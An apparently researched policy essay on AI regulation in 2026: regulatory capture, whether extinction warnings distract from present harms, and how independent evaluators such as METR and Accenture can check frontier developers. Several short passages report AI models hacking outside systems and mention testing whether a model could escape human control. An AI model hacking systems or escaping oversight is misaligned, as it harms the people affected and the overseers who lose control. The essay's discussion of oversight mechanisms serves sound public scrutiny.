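Wei and colleagues conducted only 17 interviews and did not choose the experts at random. They counted how many experts thought a channel was important but did not measure how much it changed any law. Showing people a list also makes them more likely to mention what is on it. The study left out ways industry influence might help the public, and it predates the super PACs, SB 53 and the calls for pacing.

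Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that they have. They also question the sincerity of some accusations of capture, particularly when companies make them. Their examples include accusations by LeCun and by Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that later became one of the main funders of Leading the Future.

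Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are much harsher in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They describe the companies' control of the public narrative and of regulation as a significant threat to the rule of law, and in the full title they also accuse governments of complicity. Like the experts in 2024, they give critics of the industry a reason to want stronger regulation, whereas Sacks uses the phrase "regulatory capture" to argue for less.

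### Evidence about motive from 2026

#### The stock market listings

Amodei's first essay on pacing appeared on 12 September, about ten weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November. AP reported that the sale raised about $81 billion, the most ever. Campaign Legal Center noted in September that OpenAI was also moving towards a listing. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that experts and former government evaluators told AP both companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules.

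Trent thinks that fear sells, because a product that might end civilisation must be extremely powerful and its maker sounds responsible for admitting the danger. Investors might well hear it that way. They might also hear a chief executive asking for the government to have the power to stop the company's next product, which is an odd message for prospective shareholders. American law also requires a company selling shares to disclose the important risks to its business, so silence about AI risks would have been legally dangerous for Anthropic.

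The wider timeline does not fit very well with the theory that the warnings served mainly to sell shares. Anthropic's leaders were warning about catastrophe in 2023, long before a listing was near. Amodei made his most demanding proposal on 30 November, eleven days after investors had paid for their shares. If selling those shares had been the main purpose, he could have softened the warnings by then. The incentive remained, though, because executives and staff usually have to wait months after a listing before selling their own shares, and Anthropic's share price rose on the news of its training delay.

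#### The staff letter

By Constantin's count, 1,134 employees of AI companies had signed the July statement on pacing. The number has since grown to 1,386. A lobbying strategy usually involves a few executives and their advisers. It is harder to believe that more than a thousand engineers and researchers, at companies that compete fiercely, all signed a statement they thought was false.

The employees who signed the statement had an interest in the outcome, since many employees of AI companies hold shares and would benefit if regulation protected their employer. Altman also said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, so the statement was not a revolt against management. It asked for the means to slow AI development, not for an immediate slowdown, which made it easier to sign. But staff have supported binding rules against their employers' wishes before. In September 2024, more than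 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, urged Newsom to sign SB 1047.

#### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned a few days before Amodei's September essay. According to Trent, Coxon said that the people who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and estimated the risk at more than 10 per cent within ten years.

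Trent treats the episode as part of a well-timed publicity campaign, which is hard to reconcile with the resignation. Someone who leaves a company shortly before its listing gives up a salary and usually any unvested shares, and a resignation over safety is awkward publicity for a company that sells itself as the careful one. Hubinger stayed, so he gave up less by agreeing, but few marketing departments would want a senior employee to attach that number to the product.

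Both statements are evidence that people inside Anthropic believe the warnings, but much weaker evidence that the warnings are true. Coxon's colleagues may know things that outsiders do not, but people who worry about AI are also more likely to take jobs in AI safety, where they work with others who share the worry.

### Sincerity and self-interest together

The same person can believe a warning and profit from it. People who think that powerful AI is coming, and that careful developers should build it first, are the most likely to found a company such as Anthropic. Once they have done so, they have both a principled and a financial reason to want it to stay near the front. Even if they are honest, they may examine convenient arguments less carefully than inconvenient ones, as most people do.

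People within a company also want different things. One expert Wei interviewed thought a company's sincere support for regulation could serve employees with more selfish goals, by accident or by design. An alignment researcher may want a strict audit because it would catch dangerous models, while a company lawyer may want the audit to follow the procedure the company already uses.

The best evidence comes from decisions in which a company's beliefs conflict with its profits. Mowshowitz, who wants much stricter rules than Amodei does, finds that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not. Anthropic's record on specific laws supports that judgement. OpenAI deserves less credit on its record, because it opposed the bill that most resembled its own request and changed its mind twice about whether models should need government approval.

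The companies' lobbying and conduct do not show whether a rule is good. DuPont stood to profit from the ozone treaty, but the treaty still served the public. A sincere legislator could set the coverage threshold too low and burden hundreds of harmless firms.

A company's interests suggest where a bill might contain a self-serving clause. In a bill that Anthropic supports, the parts to check are the coverage threshold, the treatment of open-weight models and the controls on chips. In one that OpenAI supports, they are any clauses that override state law or let developers choose their own limits. Google's lobbyists have preferred national rules to state ones, so in a bill that Google supports, the strength of the national rule matters most. If Meta asks for an exemption for open-weight models, legislators should check whether it would help university laboratories and start-ups or mainly Meta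 itself, which spent $5.9 million on lobbying in three months.

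## Whether warnings of catastrophe draw attention from present harms

Even a sincere company that backs a well-drafted bill could do harm if its warnings about the future led people to neglect the harm AI is doing now. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, made an early form of this objection. In March 2023 they responded to the open letter that asked developers to pause for six months. The harms of AI, they wrote, "are real and present and follow from the acts of people and corporations". They meant the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power.

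The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, made a related argument in *Artificial Power* (2025). It called artificial general intelligence "the argument to end all arguments" because the promise of it gives companies a reason to put off questions about the power they already hold.

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, renewed the objection in September 2026. Shoker complained that people were again discussing existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) while "deprioritizing a number of other safety-critical risks that exist today", such as military AI, which already helps to kill people. Hürriyet Daily News reported that Shoker also thought the warnings drew attention from mass surveillance, the environmental effects of data centres and uncontrolled hacking by AI systems. Developers also cite this hacking as a sign that more serious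 harms will follow.

In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) found the timing of the chief executives' warnings suspicious, because they came just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. Lennard thought the warnings were convenient for the companies whether or not the executives believed them.

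The objection could be about any of three groups, and each version needs its own evidence.

| Whose attention | What would show a distraction |
|---|---|
| The public | People worry less about present harms after hearing warnings of catastrophe |
| Lawmakers | Bills on present harms stall, or get less time, because of bills on frontier models |
| Research funders | Money moves from present harms to catastrophic risks |

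Every version of the distraction argument requires that warnings of catastrophe cause the neglect of present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyzes one common version, in which talk of catastrophe creates hype, hype attracts investment, and investment distracts from harm. But ChatGPT may have caused both the talk and the investment, and more investment wouldn't necessarily make anyone less concerned about a biased hiring tool.

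### What the public worries about

The best evidence on public opinion comes from Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part more than once.

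Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short opening text. A second read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

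Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed their ratings of *immediate* harms. If the warnings distracted participants from those harms, the changes should be negative.

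| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, 1 to 5 | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |

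A p-value is the chance of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would fall below 0.05 by luck alone, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

Six of the seven changes are positive, though only one is clearly distinguishable from zero. The seventh, a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, suggests that people who had read about extinction thought bias or misinformation would matter less, but it just misses the usual cutoff for statistical significance. The larger third experiment did not reproduce the fall, and the published figures imply that a fall of more than about 0.2 points among its participants is unlikely. But half the participants in the second experiment were British and all those in the third were American,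 so the fall could be real in Britain.

In the first and third experiments, the headlines did raise participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 and 0.25 points on the five-point scale. Whichever headlines they had read, participants still thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

This is good evidence that a warning of catastrophe does not by itself make people care less about present harms, but it doesn't rule out subtler effects. Participants read five headlines in one sitting, whereas the public has heard such warnings for years. Participants could also raise one rating without lowering another. On a newspaper's front page, a story about extinction may replace one about a faulty benefits system, and the experiment did not test for that. Hoes put it more cautiously than the paper's title, telling the University of Zurich that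 discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

Warnings of extinction may not be the best way to hold the public's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and reported that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They wanted to mobilise the public and thought that campaigns about existential risk had failed to.

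### What lawmakers act on

A legislative committee has limited hours, so it can't take up every risk that a survey participant can worry about at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly points out that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open how institutions set their agendas, spend money and use their experts. Wei's experts named agenda-setting more often than any other kind of company influence.

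Government discussions in 2023 lend the objection some support. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that existential risk from AI came up at the White House and in Downing Street before the British government held its AI Safety Summit that November. In June, *Nature* had published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Some legislators agreed with the critics. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes a House of Lords finding that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

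*The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) sorts 210 bills affecting the AI industry that American states considered in 2025.

| Subject | Share of the 2025 classifications |
|---|---|
| High-risk automated decisions, such as those about loans or housing | 11.7% |
| Disclosure and labelling of AI-generated content | 10.9% |
| Employment | 9.6% |
| Health | 8.8% |
| AI safety, such as testing and protection for whistleblowers | 5.4% |
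| Chatbots | 3.8% |
| Frontier and foundation models | 2.9% |
| Biometrics, such as face recognition | 0.8% |

Even if every bill in the safety category were about catastrophe, the safety and frontier categories together would make up 8.3 per cent of the bills, less than employment alone. By October 2025, 20 of the bills had passed both houses of a state legislature. Two of these, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, were about frontier models. Five were about chatbots and five about health care, including one bill that was about both.

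The pattern continued in 2026, when legislators in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI bills. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) counted close to 100 chatbot bills in 34 states, at least a dozen of which became law. Engine lobbies for start-ups and has a reason to stress how many rules they face, but Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) gives almost the same number of chatbot bills. In the same session, Illinois became the third state with a law on catastrophic risks from frontier models, and Connecticut included rules for frontier developers in a bill that also covers chatbots and young people's safety.

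Many of the new laws address specific harms. Washington requires companion chatbots to respond when a user expresses thoughts of self-harm, and separately gives people a property right in their forged digital likeness. Oregon lets individuals sue chatbot companies. California legislators passed a bill that would stop employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that no other state has such a ban. The bill was awaiting the governor's decision in mid-September.

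Congress has done less about either concern. Future of Privacy Forum counted one federal law between 2023 and 2025, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes, within 48 hours. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reported that the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act, a bill on age verification and chatbots, in 2026. Congress had passed no law on frontier models by the start of December.

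#### What the counts leave out

Bill counts are a rough measure of attention. One bill on frontier AI can take up more hearings than ten bills on labelling AI images, and nobody knows how many more chatbot bills would have passed if the developers had never mentioned extinction. The counts still rule out the strongest form of the objection, that legislators were too busy with catastrophic risks to act on anything else.

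The bill counts are much less informative about the harms that most concern Shoker. American states do not control the armed forces, so even a very active state legislature could do nothing about AI in warfare. The count for surveillance is also low, with fewer bills on biometrics than on frontier models. Some workplace bills also cover surveillance, but the number of bills on chatbots and employment can't show that lawmakers are paying enough attention to government surveillance.

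Colorado weakened an important law on present harms while frontier laws were spreading. Its AI Act of 2024 would have required companies to assess and manage the risks of AI in consequential decisions. In May 2026, before the act took effect, the state replaced it with a law based mainly on notice and disclosure. Engine attributes the change to legal and political pressure, including a lawsuit that the US Justice Department joined. Opponents attacked the act directly, and there is no sign that they needed warnings of extinction to do so.

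### Where research money goes

Of the versions of this charge, the claim that warnings of catastrophe divert money from present harms has the least evidence, partly because nobody keeps a complete account of who pays for which kind of AI research. The large grants donors have announced do not suggest that funding for work on present harms disappeared after the warnings of 2023. That November, ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, promised more than $200 million for work on AI's effects on democracy, rights and workers. In October 2025, Humanity AI, a coalition that also includes Ford and MacArthur, promised $500 million over five years. For comparison, Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on catastrophic risk, offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research in early 2025.

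These sums cover different periods and kinds of work, so they do not show which field has more money. They also come from different donors. If a donor who cares about extinction would otherwise have paid for pandemic research, a grant for AI safety takes nothing from people who study biased algorithms. Diversion would involve a funder moving money from the study of present harms to AI safety.

The British government came close to shifting its attention from present harms to catastrophic ones in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the body would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It wanted the institute to concentrate on serious security risks, but those included fraud and child sexual abuse, which are present harms. The change therefore moved effort between present harms as well as towards catastrophic ones.

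WIRED reported in March 2025 that the US government had removed references to both AI safety and AI fairness from its instructions to scientists who work with the US AI Safety Institute. A change of administration probably explains this better than competition between the two fields.

A shortage of experts may matter more than a shortage of money. A computer scientist who spends a year testing whether a model can escape human control can't spend that year testing whether it gives women poor medical advice. Tracking where researchers moved and what they had worked on before would test this version of the argument better than adding up grants.

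### Enforcing the laws that already exist

Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, worries that the debate over new laws distracts from the ones already in force. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's first essay on pacing, she wrote that there is "no AI exemption from laws already on the books" and that officials can already charge companies and their chief executives over dangerous or defective products. *A Reminder From Lina Khan* (Wright, 2026) describes the precedent she cited, a 1934 Supreme Court decision about sweets.

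The Keppel company sold penny sweets to children and hid a penny in a few of the packets, which in effect made them a lottery. Competitors who thought this wrong lost business unless they copied it. The court held that the commission could forbid the practice as an unfair method of competition, even though it was not a crime, because it penalised companies that refused to join in.

Khan thinks the same reasoning could apply to an AI company that does something dangerous knowing that its competitors may have to follow. In the prisoner's dilemma that developers describe, the commission would penalize racing. The companies would not need an agreement among themselves, so they would not need an antitrust exemption. Karpf used Khan's argument to oppose letting the industry shape its own rules.

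In September 2025, after Khan had left, the commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots at seven companies, including Meta and xAI, and asked how they tested the products for safety. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It was seeking documents about safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

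Existing law works best when someone has already suffered harm. If a company lies about its chatbot's safety, or a lender's software discriminates against black applicants, officials can act without a new statute. It is much less clear whether they could stop a company from training a model that has no customers yet. They would have to persuade a court that the training itself was an unfair practice, probably using evidence held by the company. The Federal Trade Commission also usually can't fine a company for its first unfair practice, so the first penalty may be only an order not to do it again.

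Enforcement also depends on who runs the agency. Khan advised people to take news of the commission's investigations "with a huge grain of salt", because its chairman has said that President Trump decides what it does. ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) reports that Khan also wants Congress to pass new laws, as it did for railways, medicines and nuclear power. Her argument therefore supports enforcing existing laws now, while Congress debates additional ones.

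### Measures that serve both concerns

Some people who worry about catastrophe reply that concern about one danger usually makes people more receptive to others. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* makes this argument and cites Hoes and Gilardi in support. The dangers may also be directly linked. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harm AI does to society now can make other existential risks worse. For example, a country where nobody trusts the news would find it harder to respond to a pandemic or a rogue AI system.

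The claim is easier to test on particular rules.

New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Orrick. A reporting office could in principle collect warnings about both catastrophic and present harms, since the same company often has evidence of both. What it receives depends on how the law defines an incident. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A hundred suicides after conversations with a chatbot would do more harm than many incidents that meet this definition, but they would fall outside it because each is a separate event. To cover them, legislators would have to write a second definition, perhaps based on a pattern of similar injuries.

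Illinois will require outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028. In 2026, California legislators worked on bills that would make companies that run companion chatbots pay for independent audits of child safety, with a report to the state attorney general (Steptoe, *State AI Legislative Tracker*, 2026). Both measures require auditors who can get access to a model and understand how it behaves, so each would help create the profession that the other requires. The auditors would still have to run different tests, because a model that refuses to help make a weapon may still flatter a depressed teenager.

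Under liability law, a duty to take reasonable care applies whether an injury affects one person or a million. A company that expects to pay for harm therefore has a reason to prevent both kinds of injury. Liability works less well for the largest disasters, because no company could pay for them. Engine also fears that Oregon's law will invite bad-faith claims against small companies.

These measures can address both present harms and catastrophic risks if legislators design them to. But a frontier AI law copied from California's would do little for a worker fired because of a faulty algorithm, and a chatbot law would not stop a company from losing control of a model it had never released.

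### Where the two concerns compete

The clearest conflict is over preemption, because Congress could pass a strong law on frontier models and cancel state consumer protections in the same bill. A bill that overrides state laws "on catastrophic risk from frontier models" would leave those protections in place, while one that overrides state laws "regulating artificial intelligence" could cancel them.

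| State law | Narrow version | Broad version |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois | Overridden | Overridden |
| Washington's rule on chatbots and self-harm | Survives | Overridden |
| Oregon's right to sue chatbot companies | Survives | Overridden |
| Colorado's ban on health insurers denying cover solely because of AI-generated group data | Survives | Overridden |

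The ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House passed in 2025 was close to the broad version of preemption, though it had exceptions. Supporters then tried and failed to add preemption to the annual defence bill. In December 2025, after that attempt, President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court and federal agencies to withhold some broadband money from states whose rules the administration considered onerous.

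Business groups still ask for national rules, and some object to far more than frontier laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, wants "a consistent national approach". *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) describes a landscape report that covers chatbots, watermarks and digital copies of people as well as frontier developers. The association has a fair complaint that conflicting definitions make compliance more expensive. But a national law that answered the whole complaint would replace many of the protections that states have just passed. A frontier bill would be a natural place to attach such a law, because legislators who fear catastrophe would find the bill hard to vote against.

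Warnings of catastrophe could weaken protections against present harms, as critics fear, without changing anyone's mind about those harms. A senator might care about both chatbots and catastrophe, but accept the loss of the chatbot laws in exchange for controls on dangerous models. Amodei's proposed federal floor would avoid this trade, as long as the bill applied it to chatbots, employment and insurance as well as frontier safety.

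Enforcement can involve a less visible trade-off between catastrophic risks and present harms. California's attorney general enforces SB 53 and would also receive the child-safety audits. If the office has ten AI specialists and the legislature gives it a second law to enforce without more money, specialists who read frontier developers' safety reports have less time for audits of children's chatbots. Legislators can avoid this by funding each duty separately.

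## Who would check the developers, and how they could stay independent

Most of the rules under discussion depend on an outsider being able to examine a developer's model and report honestly on it. Four kinds of checker could do this. Amodei favours embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer. A second option is a *self-regulatory organisation*, a body that an industry runs or funds to set and enforce rules for its members, sometimes under a government agency. The planned AI version would copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. The other two are government institutes, which test models with the developer's consent, and a statutory regulator, which can require testing.

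| | Who pays | Who appoints the checkers | What they can see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Anthropic pays Accenture; donors pay METR | Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | Nothing, though METR can publish |
| Body modelled on FINRA | Mostly the industry | Undecided | Models before release | Undecided |
| Government institute, such as Britain's AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | Government | Whatever the developer agrees to | Nothing |
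| Statutory regulator, such as the EU's AI Office | Taxpayers | Government | Documents and models, on demand | Sales of a model in the EU |

The AI Office has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. Its reach is weakest over a model that a company uses only internally.

### What the companies promised at the White House

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence draws mainly on the first kind of checker. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September. It has four layers, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

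1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that the fixes happen.

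Banks organise their risk management in much the same way, and it is a reasonable plan for a well-run company, but every layer ultimately reports to the company's own board. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Executives could also brush aside warnings from an internal team like the one in the second layer, and the Accord names nobody outside the company who could overrule them.

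The Accord also has no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The text leaves open the possibility of later laws or regulations. Basu reported that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", whereas Sacks treated it as the job done. The same day, senators blocked a bill that would have required review of frontier models.

A developer's promise to undergo independent audits may still have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, which might include a company that advertised such audits and then avoided them. Enforcement would depend on the commission choosing to bring a case.

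### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

As far as is known, Anthropic has gone further than the other signatories. It first named an evaluator on 18 September, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would test models and their safeguards and assess alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in expanding this kind of work.

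Accenture is also a large Anthropic customer. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, noted that no other organisation had a bigger deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly, though it said in the same announcement that pooled or government money would be better but was not yet available. There were also no standards for what an embedded evaluator should see or how it should report.

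METR, which takes no money from AI companies, followed on 15 October. Six of its staff now have desks and equipment at Anthropic and can use the company's internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides whether a given passage falls into one. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which works on biological risks, as an evaluator, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face.

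METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. METR was unpaid, and its agreement let Anthropic review and edit the summary before METR approved it. METR had ten business days to test the model and otherwise relied mostly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. These terms are better than some earlier ones.

#### What closer access has turned up

METR has already publicly corrected Anthropic, its host. In its August risk report, Anthropic said its research had sped up, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two and a higher figure considered plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

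The difference matters because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for this risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold. METR would be unlikely to publish that if its only purpose were to make Anthropic look good.

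METR published its assessment on 5 November, almost four months after the date it was assessing. Brinsa notes that Anthropic could also decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its conclusions depended on them, which is a useful protection but does not let anyone else check the conclusions.

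Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about the redactions. White (2026), who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied a week later that the company could not give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess. The commercial secrets may well be real, but Anthropic wants the public to trust an outside evaluator while refusing to let elected legislators see what that evaluator saw.

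### Karpf's objection and the replies

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that those supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He thinks evaluators without that backing would end up more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved accounts hiding the debts of the energy company Enron. In 2000, the year before Enron collapsed, it paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, which gave Andersen a strong reason not to upset its client.

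The comparison fits Accenture better than METR because Accenture, unlike METR, has other business with Anthropic. (Accenture was once Andersen's sister firm, Andersen Consulting, but it broke away before the Enron scandal and had no part in it.) Congress responded to Enron in 2002 by banning auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, but no such rule covers AI evaluators.

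#### Pay and the revolving door

Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators, and how much. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators earn a fifth of that for doing similar work alongside Anthropic's staff, he expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic. If they earn the same, the money will come from people with a stake in the company.

Funding evaluators independently is easier than keeping them from moving to jobs at the companies they check. Paying a hundred evaluators $400,000 each would cost $40 million a year, or 0.08 per cent of the revenue of a company taking in $50 billion. A levy could raise that without letting any company choose who gets it. Restricting evaluators' later jobs is harder. American law bars senior bank examiners from working for a bank for a year if they were recently in charge of examining it. But far fewer people can evaluate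 a frontier model than can examine a bank, and a long ban might deter the best candidates from becoming evaluators.

#### Whether METR is independent

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, for several reasons. METR works from a research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies, and has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to AI company staff. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to stand aside. METR had only about 35 employees to watch a company of thousands. It accepts no cash from developers but does accept free use of their models, which would otherwise be expensive. Anthropic could also end the arrangement at any time.

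Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a RAND Corporation programme. Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic, paid for that programme. Gyges suspects that the donors intended the money for METR, but admits to having no proof.

METR's description of its funding and policies addresses some doubts about its independence. It lists its donors, refuses donations that employees of frontier developers make or direct, acknowledges that it gets free use of models, and has a policy of disclosing any conflict of interest it can't remove. It also gets money from sources with no obvious reason to protect Anthropic, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the British government's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. Its record is better evidence of independence than any of these policies, because it has repeatedly published findings that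 the companies hosting it would have preferred to avoid.

None of that helps with the last point. METR can stay on good terms with Anthropic and still be honest, but it needs Anthropic's permission to keep investigating. People who describe METR as a check on Anthropic are also asking it to do a job that it once said it wasn't doing. An older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, was frank about METR's limits, explaining that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

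METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) estimated that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. Anthropic's expected spending with Accenture averages $200 million a year, forty times the estimate for one of those lines. If spending on both continues at that scale, the evaluator with the commercial relationship will have most of the staff.

### The standards body that the developers are planning

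On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory organisation, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. The idea came from Hassabis, who in July had called for an American organisation to test the most powerful systems before release. He thought the industry would have to provide most of the money, because the work needs expensive experts and a lot of computing power. The three companies had not agreed on how to proceed. Two weeks later, all six signatories of the Accord promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, which could also lead to such an organisation.

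FINRA is a more demanding model than the word "self-regulatory" suggests. American law requires almost every firm that sells securities to the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, has to approve FINRA's rules and can hear appeals against its decisions. FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the industry. Brokers fund FINRA through fees, but they can't replace an examiner they dislike.

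An AI body funded by the industry but without these powers would be a trade association that runs tests. Gomez's complaint about a "cartel" is largely about who would write the rules. Requiring a federal agency to approve the rules, and board seats to go to people outside the largest developers, would partly address it.

The nuclear industry offers some encouragement. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff to inspect one another's plants. The companies took it seriously partly because another accident anywhere could have shut down all their plants. AI developers might have a similar interest in stopping the least careful among them. But the nuclear inspectors were also backed by a federal regulator that could shut a plant, and they kept their findings confidential. That secrecy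 would do little to reassure a public that already distrusts AI companies.

A legal mandate gives a checker the power to act but doesn't ensure that it will investigate warnings properly, and FINRA's own record is mixed. In 2009, a committee of its board found that the organisation had failed to follow up credible warnings about Allen Stanford, whose $7 billion fraud ran until that year. The Securities and Exchange Commission also failed to uncover Bernard Madoff's fraud, despite years of detailed complaints.

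A standards body could be most useful on technical matters, where there is less disagreement. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said in October that evaluators' methods are so inconsistent that their results are hard to compare, EconoTimes reported. She added that testing a model alone can miss the effect of the software around it, which may let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Agreed methods would help all checkers, including those that work for governments.

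### Power without a procedure

Governments can also fail as checkers. The bank supervisors Amodei cites, for example, have sometimes grown too close to the banks. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found its staff too deferential to the firms they supervised. In 2012 the New York Fed fired Carmen Segarra, an examiner stationed at Goldman Sachs, who alleged that her superiors had pressed her to soften a critical finding. The New York Fed denied that this was why it fired her, and a court dismissed her lawsuit without ruling on what had happened.

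The American government has also shown that it can stop a frontier model without an AI law. An executive order in June 2026 set up what it called a voluntary framework for the government to examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to take Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market for 19 days. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

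In one sense the episode is evidence against capture, because an industry that controlled its regulator would have prevented it. Companies also have fewer drafts to weaken when officials can act without a long rulemaking. A government may need to be able to act within days to respond to a model that turns out to be dangerous.

Discretion of this kind invites favouritism instead. A company that doesn't know what will get its model withdrawn has a strong reason to stay on good terms with whoever decides. A withdrawal could also cost far more than lobbying. If the company with $50 billion in revenue earned a fifth of it from two models, losing them for 19 days would cost about $520 million, nearly 150 times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year.

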